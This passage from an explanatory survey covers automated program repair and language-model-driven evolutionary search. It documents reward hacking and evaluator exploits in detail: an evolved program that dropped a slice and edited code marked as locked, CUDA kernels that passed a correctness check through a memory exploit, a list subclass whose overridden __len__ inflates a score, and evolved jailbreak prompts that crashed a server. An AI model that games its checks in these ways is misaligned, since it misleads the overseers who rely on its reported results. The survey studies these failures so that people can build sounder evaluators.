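Kali did at least as well as the other three systems on both counts. Passing the tests in this benchmark was therefore poor evidence that a system could write a repair, since a system that only removed code passed just as often. The result also means that the earlier experiments gave no evidence that GenProg's crossover, population and copied statements were helping. They might help on programs with more thorough tests, where deleting a feature would make a test fail.

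Qi and colleagues suggest using Kali to find bugs rather than fix them, because its edits often landed on the line that the developers later changed.

### Judging repairs with a second set of tests

Deciding whether a repair is right by reading it takes judgement. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) avoided relying on such judgement by using two independent sets of tests, one to guide the repair and one to check it. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. The instructor had written one set of tests from the assignment's description. The tool KLEE generated most of the other set, which exercised every branch of the instructor's solution.

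The main experiment used the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. Smith and colleagues gave GenProg all or some of those tests and made 20 attempts at each combination of version and test selection, or 62,240 runs in all. GenProg found a repair in 26% of the runs and for 60% of the versions. By definition, each repair passed all the tests GenProg was given, but the median repair passed only 75% of the second set. Since these sets had between six and ten tests each, a typical repair failed about two. RSRepair, which the paper calls by its original name, TrpAutoRepair, had the same median.

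If a program already passed most of its tests, the systems were about as likely to break something in the second set as to fix something. They produced better repairs when they had more tests, and when they used the instructor's tests instead of the generated ones. Shortening a repair after the search did not make it more reliable, although the same clean-up can fix an overfitted formula.

The students were in a similar position to GenProg, because they could see how many of the instructor's tests they passed but not what the tests were. Their fixes also overfitted, and the automated repairs were no worse. This is a fair defence of GenProg, but the comparison covers only beginners working on programs of about 20 lines.

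The 75% is a share of tests, and a repair that passes three quarters of its tests is still wrong, so the figure is not comparable with the five correct repairs out of 110.

### The response from GenProg's authors and the field

GenProg's authors took part in the correction. Claire Le Goues, the lead author of the 2012 study, also co-wrote the Smith study, which describes using the same tests to build and judge repairs as a shortcoming of earlier evaluations. Westley Weimer commented on a draft of the paper by Qi and colleagues. The benchmark's maintainers were already correcting its scripts, but the libtiff scripts still checked only for a successful exit when that paper went to press.

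The 2009 paper won a Most Influential Paper award in 2019. Langdon's bibliography links it to a talk by Le Goues called "It does what you say, not what you mean". Qi and colleagues gave a Most Influential Paper talk in 2025.

Researchers now call a repair "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" only if it does what it should. They also began to use more than the tests to choose between plausible repairs. Prophet, for instance, learned from successful human fixes and ranked similar candidates higher. It correctly fixed 14 of the 105 bugs in GenProg's benchmark, compared with two for GenProg.

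Even experts find it hard to decide which repairs are correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of the problem. In one, 35 professional developers judged 189 repairs, with five developers judging each, and all five agreed on only 118. In another, researchers ran generated tests on 257 repairs that people had labelled correct. The tests flagged 16, of which ten were wrong and six were false alarms.

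### Repairs written by language models

Most research on automated repair now uses language models, and the usual benchmark is SWE-bench. A system receives a description of a problem in a real open-source project and changes the code to solve it. It succeeds if the changed code passes the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. The system doesn't see these tests, whereas GenProg used its tests to choose every parent. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known version, has 500 tasks that people have checked.

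Hiding the tests stops a system from fitting its repair to them, but hidden tests can still be too weak to catch a wrong repair. In one task, the right fix had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The official test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 repairs without that step passed. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a similar gap in its own example, where the tests check one function but never the web-address code that depends on it.

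*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 passing repairs from three systems. SWE-bench had been running only the test files that the developers changed for their fix. When the researchers ran all the project's tests, 68 of the repairs failed. They also generated new inputs and found 260 repairs that behaved differently from the developers' fix. Different behavior isn't necessarily wrong, so they examined 77 of these by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and couldn't decide on the other 51.

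Applying those proportions to all 260, and adding the 23 repairs that only the projects' own tests caught, puts the share of wrong repairs at roughly 11% if all the undecided ones are right and 31% if they are all wrong.

*UTBoost* (2025) identified 169 wrong repairs that SWE-bench Verified had passed, and another 176 on a smaller version of the benchmark. Some of the errors came from the code that reads the test results. Wu and colleagues report that correcting this code changed 79 verdicts on Verified without adding any tests.

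The largest re-test is *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which covered 11,041 passing repairs from the 30 highest-ranked systems at the end of 2025. A language model wrote new tests for the code around each official fix. It then wrote incorrect repairs that could still pass, and more tests to catch them. Of the original repairs, 2,184 (20%) failed the new tests, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

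Some of those rejections may be mistakes. When Yu and colleagues read the new tests, they found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before reporting their main result. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15%. The official tests can have the same fault, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written for one fix may reject other valid ones.

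Yu and colleagues also read 100 of the rejected repairs. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. These differ from GenProg's typical failure, which was to remove the feature.

A stricter standard is whether a project would accept the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written contributions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. But maintainers also care about style and readability, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that these maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes.

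### When a language model repairs against visible tests

The closest modern parallel to GenProg is a system that writes its own tests and revises its code until the code passes them. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with such a system on 449 tasks, using hidden tests for the final evaluation.

| Model | Stage | Pass the visible tests | Of those, fail the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First attempt | 229 | 50 (22%) |
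| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25%) |
| GPT-4o | First attempt | 176 | 58 (33%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (36%) |

Revising against the visible tests gave each model 22 more repairs that passed them. For Claude, the number that also passed the hidden tests rose by eight, while the number that failed them rose by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were nine and 13. Revision therefore produced more good repairs, but more than half of the increase came from repairs that failed the hidden tests.

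### Whether the share of wrong repairs has fallen

About 95% of GenProg's passing repairs were wrong, while most estimates for language models on SWE-bench are between about 10% and 30%. The bugs, tests and methods of judging all differ, so these figures don't reliably measure how far the share has fallen, but it is hard to doubt that it has fallen. In the 2025 study, 617 of the 877 repairs behaved the same as the developers' fix on generated inputs. If the true share is still near 95%, those inputs must have missed most of the wrong repairs.

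This can happen even if the tests haven't improved. Suppose correct repairs always pass and wrong ones pass 5% of the time. If one proposed repair in 1,000 is correct, 98% of the repairs that pass will be wrong, but if half are correct, fewer than 5% of those that pass will be wrong. Very few of GenProg's blind rearrangements were correct, whereas a language model reads the description of the problem first.

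It is much less clear whether the share is still falling. On the same 11,041 repairs, the tests from *UTBoost* rejected 105, or 1%, and those from Yu and colleagues rejected 20%. Because the choice of tests alone can change the rate twentyfold, comparing studies from different years can't reveal a trend. Wu and colleagues decline to combine the published rates for this reason.

The problem also persists on harder tasks. Yu and colleagues repeated their re-test on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark on which the best system solved only 46% of the full set. Scores fell by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 15 on Verified.

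## Using a language model to propose the changes

GenProg edited programs at random, whereas in language-model-driven evolution a model reads the parent program and writes the changed version. The rest of the loop stays much the same, and the evaluator's scores still determine which programs survive.

### What changes when a model writes the edit

Random changes to expression trees require closure because they join pieces without checking that they fit. A language model has learned from existing code how the parts of a program fit together, so designers can drop the function and terminal sets and evolve ordinary Python files, with loops, data structures and calls to libraries. The model may also propose a technique that programmers already use for the problem.

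In one edit, a language model can make several changes that only work together, or directly make a change that crossover would find only by chance. In the toy task, x² + 1 differs from the target by x at every point. A model that detects this pattern in the errors can add x in one step, whereas only about one crossover in 57 from the four-program population solves the problem.

Designers can also give a language model information in plain language, which crossover cannot use. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) did this with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary system, in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. One problem was to find small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points with a certain geometric property, in a finite plane of q² points. Without hints, the search found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told AlphaEvolve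 that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, but did not describe one. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^1.5 points, and eventually matched the known size.

Code from a language model usually runs, but not always. A model has more chances to make a mistake when it writes a whole program than when it edits a working one. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues had small models write programs from scratch for several optimisation tasks. On one task, 38% of the attempts ended in an error. On another, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a valid program in only 1,612 of 8,000 attempts.

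The main drawback is that calling a language model can take far more computation than scoring the program it returns, whereas a crossover takes almost none.

### The loop behind FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) set the pattern that AlphaEvolve (2025) extended. The comparison below comes from AlphaEvolve's developers, as Georgiev and colleagues reproduce it.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
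|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Programs requested from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| What the prompt contains | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, other context and feedback |
| Benefit from a larger model | None | Yes |
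| Scores optimised | One | One or several |

OpenEvolve is an open-source system built on the same lines. In all of them, the user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, and in AlphaEvolve also a description of the problem. The starting program is typically naive, but it runs. The loop then looks roughly like this:

```
archive = the starting program and its score, copied to each island
repeat:
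    pick an island
    parent = one of its better programs
    examples = a few other programs from the archive, with scores
    prompt = problem description + parent + examples + feedback
    edit = language_model(prompt)
    child = parent with the edit applied
    run the evaluator on child
    if the score is good enough, add child to the island
    every so often, copy good programs to another island
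return the best program found
```

The archive replaces the generations of classic genetic programming. A good program can stay in it and serve as a parent long after its children have appeared. The system picks parents partly at random, as in a tournament. Including other programs in the prompt lets the model combine ideas from several of them, which is the closest this method comes to crossover.

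The model can return a complete program or an edit. In OpenEvolve's edit format, it quotes the lines to change and gives their replacements, and the system makes the substitution. The evaluator runs the resulting program and returns a score, sometimes with error messages or timings that go into a later prompt.

Islands are subpopulations that evolve separately. They slow the spread of any one program, which gives a different approach time to improve before it competes with the overall leader. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve with 3 to 12 islands and populations of 200 to 600. Between 15% and 30% of the programs migrated between islands at set intervals.

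Model calls take a lot of computation, so it matters how the evolved program uses its running time. Suppose the task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating any triangles or four-sided loops. A traditional search adds and removes lines one at a time and can try millions of arrangements. FunSearch instead evolved a program that generates an arrangement. This helps if a short program can generate the best arrangement, as is true of the best answers to many mathematical problems.

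In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for an arrangement. Each candidate program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement so far, and its score is that of the best arrangement it finds. One model call can lead to millions of quick trials. Early in a run, programs that explore widely tend to score best, and later ones make small refinements. In generaliser mode, the program must work for problems of any size, and its score depends on its performance over a range of sizes.

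### What the searches have found

FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible in a grid without any three lying on a line. It also found better rules for packing items into bins. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

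One improvement concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a way to build them in a p × p × p grid whose edges wrap around, for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The set has at most

p³ ÷ 4 + 7p² ÷ 8 − 1 ÷ 8

points, which is 53 of the 125 points when p is 5. The gain over the previous bound is only in the smaller terms. Google DeepMind's Deep Think model proved the formula, and its AlphaProof system turned the proof into one that a computer can check. For a result like this, nobody has to trust the fitness function, because the proof covers every such prime and not just those used in scoring.

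For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve to 11 outside mathematicians for three months, who ran more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers. The method also works on practical code. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, used its own system, ShinkaEvolve, to improve code its team had written for a programming contest. The code turns a problem into logical conditions for a solver, and each version was scored by the solver's running time. After 320 trials, which cost about $60, the solver finished about ten times faster.

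A stronger language model helps, but not in every setting. On one of the simpler problems, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token, so the cheap model cost less overall. However, the cheap model could not produce the most elaborate Nikodym sets. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheap one, perhaps because a weaker model adds variety.

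### Evolution against repeated sampling

A language model can also write many programs independently, without parents or an archive, and the user can keep the best one. If that program is as good as the one evolution finds, evolution adds nothing. Researchers usually compare the two methods using the same number of programs for each. But evolutionary prompts include the parent and part of the archive, and they grow during the run, so evolution uses more tokens per program.

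Oved and colleagues found that a program proposed by evolution used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, the small units of text by which providers charge, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gave evolution roughly six times as many tokens. They reran the comparison with equal token use for three evolutionary systems, with 40 runs of 200 steps each on every task. The table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best from sampling, so 1.05 means evolution did 5% better. Each range covers the three systems.

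| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tried |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tried |
| Planning data transfers | 0.99–1.05 | not tried | 1.53–1.59 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.02–1.04 | not tried | 1.15–1.25 |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 1.00 | not tried | 1.06–1.15 |

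With GPT-5 mini, evolution's advantage was 5% or less on 12 of the 15 pairs of task and system, including one where it was slightly behind. The other three pairs were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that editing keeps helping on this problem because a good answer can still be improved many times. Their Gemini results complicate this explanation, because evolution's advantage on the data-transfer task was more than 50% with Gemini but almost zero with GPT-5 mini.

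The comparison also slightly favours sampling. It stops at the number of tokens the samples used, about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' total. By then the sampling scores had almost levelled off, while evolution was still improving. The study does show that counting programs instead of tokens exaggerates the benefit of evolution, but it can't show what evolution adds to a stronger model, because all three models are small ones from 2025.

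An exploit caused a second exaggeration. Before Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs, the largest advantage in the study was on transaction scheduling, where one evolutionary system scored 5.06 times as high as sampling. Its winning program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator measured how quickly the schedule finished without checking that it was complete. When the researchers accepted only complete schedules, the ratio fell to 1.02.

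### CacheCraft: the missing slice

Poudel and colleagues describe a similar failure in unusual detail. When a language model reads a long text, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the text for each word it writes. For a long text, these can take up as much memory as the model itself. Their project, CacheCraft, evolved programs that decide which tokens' keys and values to keep.

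A candidate has two parts. One scores every token by how useful it looks, and the other selects the k tokens with the highest scores. The evaluator discards the rest and tests Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on RULER, a benchmark with 13 subtasks, such as finding a fact hidden in a long text. If the program must discard 88% of a 4,096-token text, k is about 490.

With everything kept, the model scores 95.7. Two of four evolutionary runs produced programs that scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding most of the text. Poudel and colleagues thought this suspiciously close, looked at which tokens the programs kept, and found that they kept all of them. The language model had changed one line:

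```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]    # before
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)         # after
```

The function `argpartition` returns the positions of all the tokens, rearranged so that the k highest-scoring ones come last, and the slice `[-k:]` keeps only those k. With k equal to 2 and five tokens that score 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, `argpartition` might return the positions 0, 2, 4, 3, 1. The slice then keeps 3 and 1, the positions of 0.7 and 0.9. Without the slice, the program returns all five positions.

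The evaluator took the returned list as the tokens to keep and never checked its length. Poudel and colleagues restored the slice in both programs, made the evaluator check the length, and reran the full test with 88% of the tokens discarded.

| Method | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| First evolved program | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Second evolved program | 95.6 | 27.0 |
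| Five existing methods | 42.2–70.6 | 42.2–70.6 |

The first program was about as good as the better existing methods, and the second was worse than all of them. The exploit had hidden this difference completely. If a program keeps every token, its scoring formula has no effect on the result, so selection cannot favour a good formula over a bad one. A program that does not use the exploit is also unlikely to catch up, because it would have to discard most of the text and still do as well as a model that had kept it all.

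In later experiments, Poudel and colleagues tried to keep the search away from the selection code. They put markers around the scoring formula and wrote in the file that only the code between them could be edited. They started three runs of 1,500 steps, each needing about a week on one high-end chip, but two stalled early. In the third, at step 1,073, the search found a sound program that scored about 90.7 with 83% of the tokens discarded. CacheCraft's best formula, which the researchers had found by a different method, scored about 91.2 under the same conditions.

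At step 1,264, a new program took over with a score of 95.6. It had edited the supposedly locked selection code and dropped the same slice. The search did not keep the sound program, so Poudel and colleagues had to go back to the earlier step to report it.

The lock was only a comment. OpenEvolve did not reject edits outside the markers, and its standard prompt did not tell the language model that any part of the file was off limits. An earlier edit in the same run had cut a locked data structure from 22 fields to five. The sound program came from a lineage that happened not to change the locked code.

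Evolution also contributed little to CacheCraft's best formula. The formula combines three signals that none of the four initial runs discovered, even though the programs had access to all three. The researchers found the signals by reviewing earlier work and wrote a starting program around them that scored about 91.2. Evolution then adjusted the weights and raised the score by about 0.2.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

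In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that writes faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A language model first translates an operation from PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, into a kernel that gives the right answer. The system then uses evolution to try to make the kernel faster, with several models proposing new versions. Each prompt contains up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest to show the model what helped.

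Sakana AI tested its AI CUDA Engineer on the 250 tasks of the KernelBench benchmark. The system's kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times over all 250. On a few operations, the speedup was more than 50 times. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reports that the company announced speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations. Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run.

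Within days, outsiders failed to reproduce the speedups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they avoided the correctness check. In a statement that Halfacree quotes, Sakana confirmed that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", along with other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised and promised to revise the paper.

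Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how an exploit of this kind works. A correctness check can go wrong like this:

```
expected = reference(input)       # leaves the right answer in memory
result = space for an output      # happens to be the same memory
candidate(input, result)          # does nothing
if result equals expected: report "correct"
```

The reference leaves the right answer in memory, so a kernel that does nothing passes the check. It also gets an excellent time because it finishes almost at once. Running it on new inputs wouldn't help, since the reference would leave the right answers for those in memory too.

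Other gaps were in the tasks. One task applied softmax, which turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, and then took the mean. That mean is always 1 ÷ n, so a program can return the right answer for every input without reading it. The task therefore doesn't measure whether the program can speed up softmax.

A huge speedup can be real, however. Multiplying a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, by a full matrix only requires scaling each row of the full matrix. If the PyTorch version also multiplies all the zeros, a kernel that skips them can be dozens of times faster and still compute the full result. Sakana reported a speedup of about 57 times for this operation, which may be real but comes more from a slow starting point than from a clever kernel.

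In their September revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that models exploit loopholes in KernelBench, with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. They ran an updated system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks with known flaws. Four kernels with a fake speedup of 100 times would add about 2 to the average over 200 tasks but barely change the median.

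These figures come from a new experiment, so they don't show how much of the February result was fake. But 1.49 times fits what Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, had expected. He said early results pointed to gains nearer 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report.

Later researchers still used Sakana's published kernels as a point of comparison, but they had to screen them first. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes taking the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems, rejecting it if it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, and moving to the next fastest until one passed.

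### Exploits that AlphaEvolve's users found

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve, too, sometimes found loopholes instead of solutions. Some came from what they call leaky verifiers, which check only finitely many points when a condition must hold at infinitely many. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, and the verifier checks it at the toy task's 21 points. The function (x − 0.02) × (x − 0.08) is positive at all of them but negative between 0.02 and 0.08. If dipping below zero improves the score, selection favors functions that dip between the checked points. Other loopholes arose when the evaluator relied on answers from a cheap language model.

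Bäuerle and colleagues call exploits a frequent failure in their study, although they don't give a rate. Some programs returned an unexpected type of data that led the evaluator to award a high score. One mathematician told them that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list and changed "the meaning of length". In Python, this takes three lines:

```
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000000
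```

Suppose the score is the number of points in a valid arrangement. The evaluator loops through the points to check that each is allowed, then calls `len` to count them. If a candidate returns three valid points in a custom list whose `__len__` method always returns a million, the list passes the check and scores a million. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but it doesn't need to here, because the call to `len` runs code that came with the candidate's answer.

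In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, another user, Bérczi (2026), planned for loopholes from the start. He ran about ten short experiments per problem instead of one long one, so that he could close any loopholes he found before the next run. In some problems involving networks with arbitrarily labelled points, a program could score well by relying on the labels. He therefore shuffled the labels several times and typically used the program's worst result as its score.

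Google DeepMind's own safety researchers had two kinds of trouble when they used AlphaEvolve to improve probes. These probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, starting from a standard one. On test data, the search closed about half the gap between the standard design and the best performance the researchers thought possible.

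However, the test results improved less than the search scores had suggested. The same design scores somewhat differently each time researchers train it, because training starts from random numbers. A search that keeps the highest scores therefore keeps some designs that scored well by luck rather than by exploiting the evaluator. Kramár and colleagues believe this explains much of the rapid early progress, and they reduced the problem by training each design several times.

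The team also used AlphaEvolve to find prompts that would get past a model's safeguards, so they could test the probes on those prompts. Some of the evolved prompts were so long that they crashed the server running the model. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so crashing the server earned a high score. The team changed the evaluator to count a missing response as a failure.

### What is new about these exploits

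Nearly all of these gaps have counterparts in the older cases.

| Recent case | Older case with a similar gap |
|---|---|
| Keeping every token, or scheduling 3 of 300 transactions | A sorting program that returns an empty list |
| A kernel that passes by leaving the reference's answer in place | A program that deletes the correct answers |
| Prompts that crash the server | Distant tic-tac-toe moves that crash the opponent |
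| Kernels that work where the timer isn't measuring | Programs that sleep to avoid using processor time |

The redefined list is different because neither expression trees nor GenProg could have produced a new kind of list unless the parts for one were already available. A language model can use anything in the programming language, including features the evaluator's designer never considered, so a candidate has many more ways to interfere with its own test.

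A language model can also work out what an evaluator probably checks. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents that work in the command line. Given only the task description, leading models could exploit the tests for 323 of them (16%). A random search has to run a great many candidates to find a gap in the tests, whereas these models could guess where one was likely to be. The study did not measure how often models would exploit tests during an ordinary evolutionary run.

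It's rarely possible to tell from an exploit alone whether the model understood what it was doing. Dropping `[-k:]` removes five characters, and a random deletion could have done the same. Poudel and colleagues used a fairly small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and its prompt never mentioned the lock. A mistake that happened to raise the score explains their case as well as an inference about the evaluator does. It's harder to believe that a model would redefine the length of a list by accident.

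A better model may not reduce the problem. Poudel and colleagues recommend a reasoning model because they expect it to stay within limits that the software doesn't enforce, but they did not test this. A model that reasons well enough to stay within those limits can also reason about what the evaluator fails to check. The rate depends on the model. In the study by Oved and colleagues, a program won by using the transaction exploit in 3 of 120 runs with GPT-5 mini, while none of the 118 winning programs they checked from Gemini 2.5 Flash used it.

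Even a low rate is enough for an exploit to spread, because selection multiplies whatever scores well. In the worst of those three runs, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at the exploit's level.

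## Estimating how much selection inflates a score

Some of the probe designs that AlphaEvolve found for Kramár and colleagues scored well by luck, while CacheCraft's winner exploited a loophole by keeping every token. Luck and loopholes both inflated scores, but their effects change differently as a search gets longer, as a simple model shows.

### The best of 1,000 candidates

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A search generates 1,000 candidates and keeps the top scorer. On average, that candidate scores about 4.6, but its true quality is about 2.3.

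The scoring isn't biased, since it overrates candidates as often as it underrates them. But a candidate is more likely to come top if its error is positive, so picking the top scorer selects for luck as well as quality. The expected true quality of a candidate with score s is

s × V ÷ (V + W)

where V is the variance of true quality and W the variance of the error. Both are 1 here, so on average half of any high score is luck. The expected error grows with the score, which makes the top scorer the candidate most likely to be overrated. For a candidate that scores 4.6, the chance that its error is positive is over 99.9%. The best candidate of the 1,000 has a true quality of about 3.2, and it usually isn't the top scorer.

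If the designer scores the winner again and the new error is independent, the expected result is 2.3, because the luck that helped it win does not carry over. The designer can also average four scores for every candidate, which halves the standard deviation of the error. The winner then scores about 3.6 and has a true quality of about 2.9. Kramár and colleagues did much the same when they trained each design several times.

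### Adding a loophole

Now suppose that one candidate in 1,000 contains a loophole worth 10 extra points, and that these candidates are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. The chance that at least one of n candidates contains the loophole is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 candidates and over 99.99% for 10,000. When at least one does, a candidate with the loophole gets the top score more than 99.9% of the time, because it scores about 10 and the best candidate without it scores about 5.

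| Candidates | Winner's true quality if no loophole exists | Chance that the loophole is present | Winner's true quality if the loophole exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | over 99.99% | 1.1 |

A longer search always helps when there is no loophole, although each tenfold increase adds less. If there is a loophole, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 makes the expected result worse. Among 10,000 candidates, about ten contain the loophole, and the search in effect picks the best of those ten, so it does no better than a search over ten candidates without the loophole.

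Scoring the winner again doesn't help either, because the loophole adds 10 points every time.

### Goodhart's law in four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail once someone optimises it.

| Variant | How the score and the goal come apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for a lucky error | Probe designs that scored well by chance |
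| Extremal | The search reaches candidates for which the score no longer tracks the goal | Carbon atoms that all occupy one point |
| Causal | Someone changes the score without changing what it should measure | A program that deletes the correct answers |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals takes advantage of the measure | None in classic genetic programming |

The model without a loophole is exactly their regressional variant. They call it unavoidable, because any inexact measure produces it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction, which here means halving every score. Both descriptions are fair, because halving gives an accurate estimate of the winner's quality but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same candidate still wins.

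The loophole is an example of the extremal variant. For scores up to about 5, half the score is a good estimate of quality, but a candidate that scores 10 is probably average. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind is stronger than it was designed for. Feldt's aircraft simulator failed in a similar way when the forces grew too large to store. *Embedded Agency* points out that this variant is harder to anticipate because the change is sudden.

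Selection can be disappointing or harmful, depending on how often large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which score equals goal plus error, for different kinds of error. If the error is normally distributed, the effect is weak. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large differences in quality, then higher scores among the top scorers go with lower quality. The loophole is a crude version of this. When one candidate in 1,000 has it, the top scorer's expected quality is 0 and the runner-up's is about 2.3.

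The causal and adversarial variants fit evolved programs less well. In Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant, the person optimising interferes with the measure, whereas GenProg's designers only selected the program that deleted the target files. A teacher who changes students' grades is an example of the causal variant. The adversarial variant needs an agent with goals of its own, and an expression tree has none. A language model that proposes the programs is harder to classify.

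### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied whether a designer could choose a score that no candidate can abuse. Their work covers reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Exploits are usually called reward hacking when the system is a trained model or an AI agent.

They compare policies, which are rules for what the system does in each situation. Write G(π) for the true reward that policy π earns on average and P(π) for its proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

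P(π) < P(π′) but G(π) > G(π′)

so that a move from π to π′ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally but rewards the robot for only some of them. The last row of the table extends their example to a robot that can act at random.

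| What the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy that counts only the attic | Proxy that counts the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen always, attic half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must clean each room either always or never. But if the robot can clean the attic half the time, this proxy ranks the first row above the third, though the owner would prefer the third.

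Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. A proxy is unhackable over all policies, including random ones, only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem. However, they also prove that every finite set of policies has a useful proxy that differs from the true reward and is still unhackable.

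The second result is of little help to genetic programming, even though programs below a fixed size are also a finite set. It shows only that a safe proxy exists, and to recognise one the designer would have to know how the true goal ranks the candidates. An ordinary sum of errors is not safe in this sense. In the toy task, x² + x + 1.001 has a total error of 0.021 and is almost right everywhere, but it ranks below the overfitted formula with 21 extra factors, which has an error of zero and can be wildly wrong between the data points.

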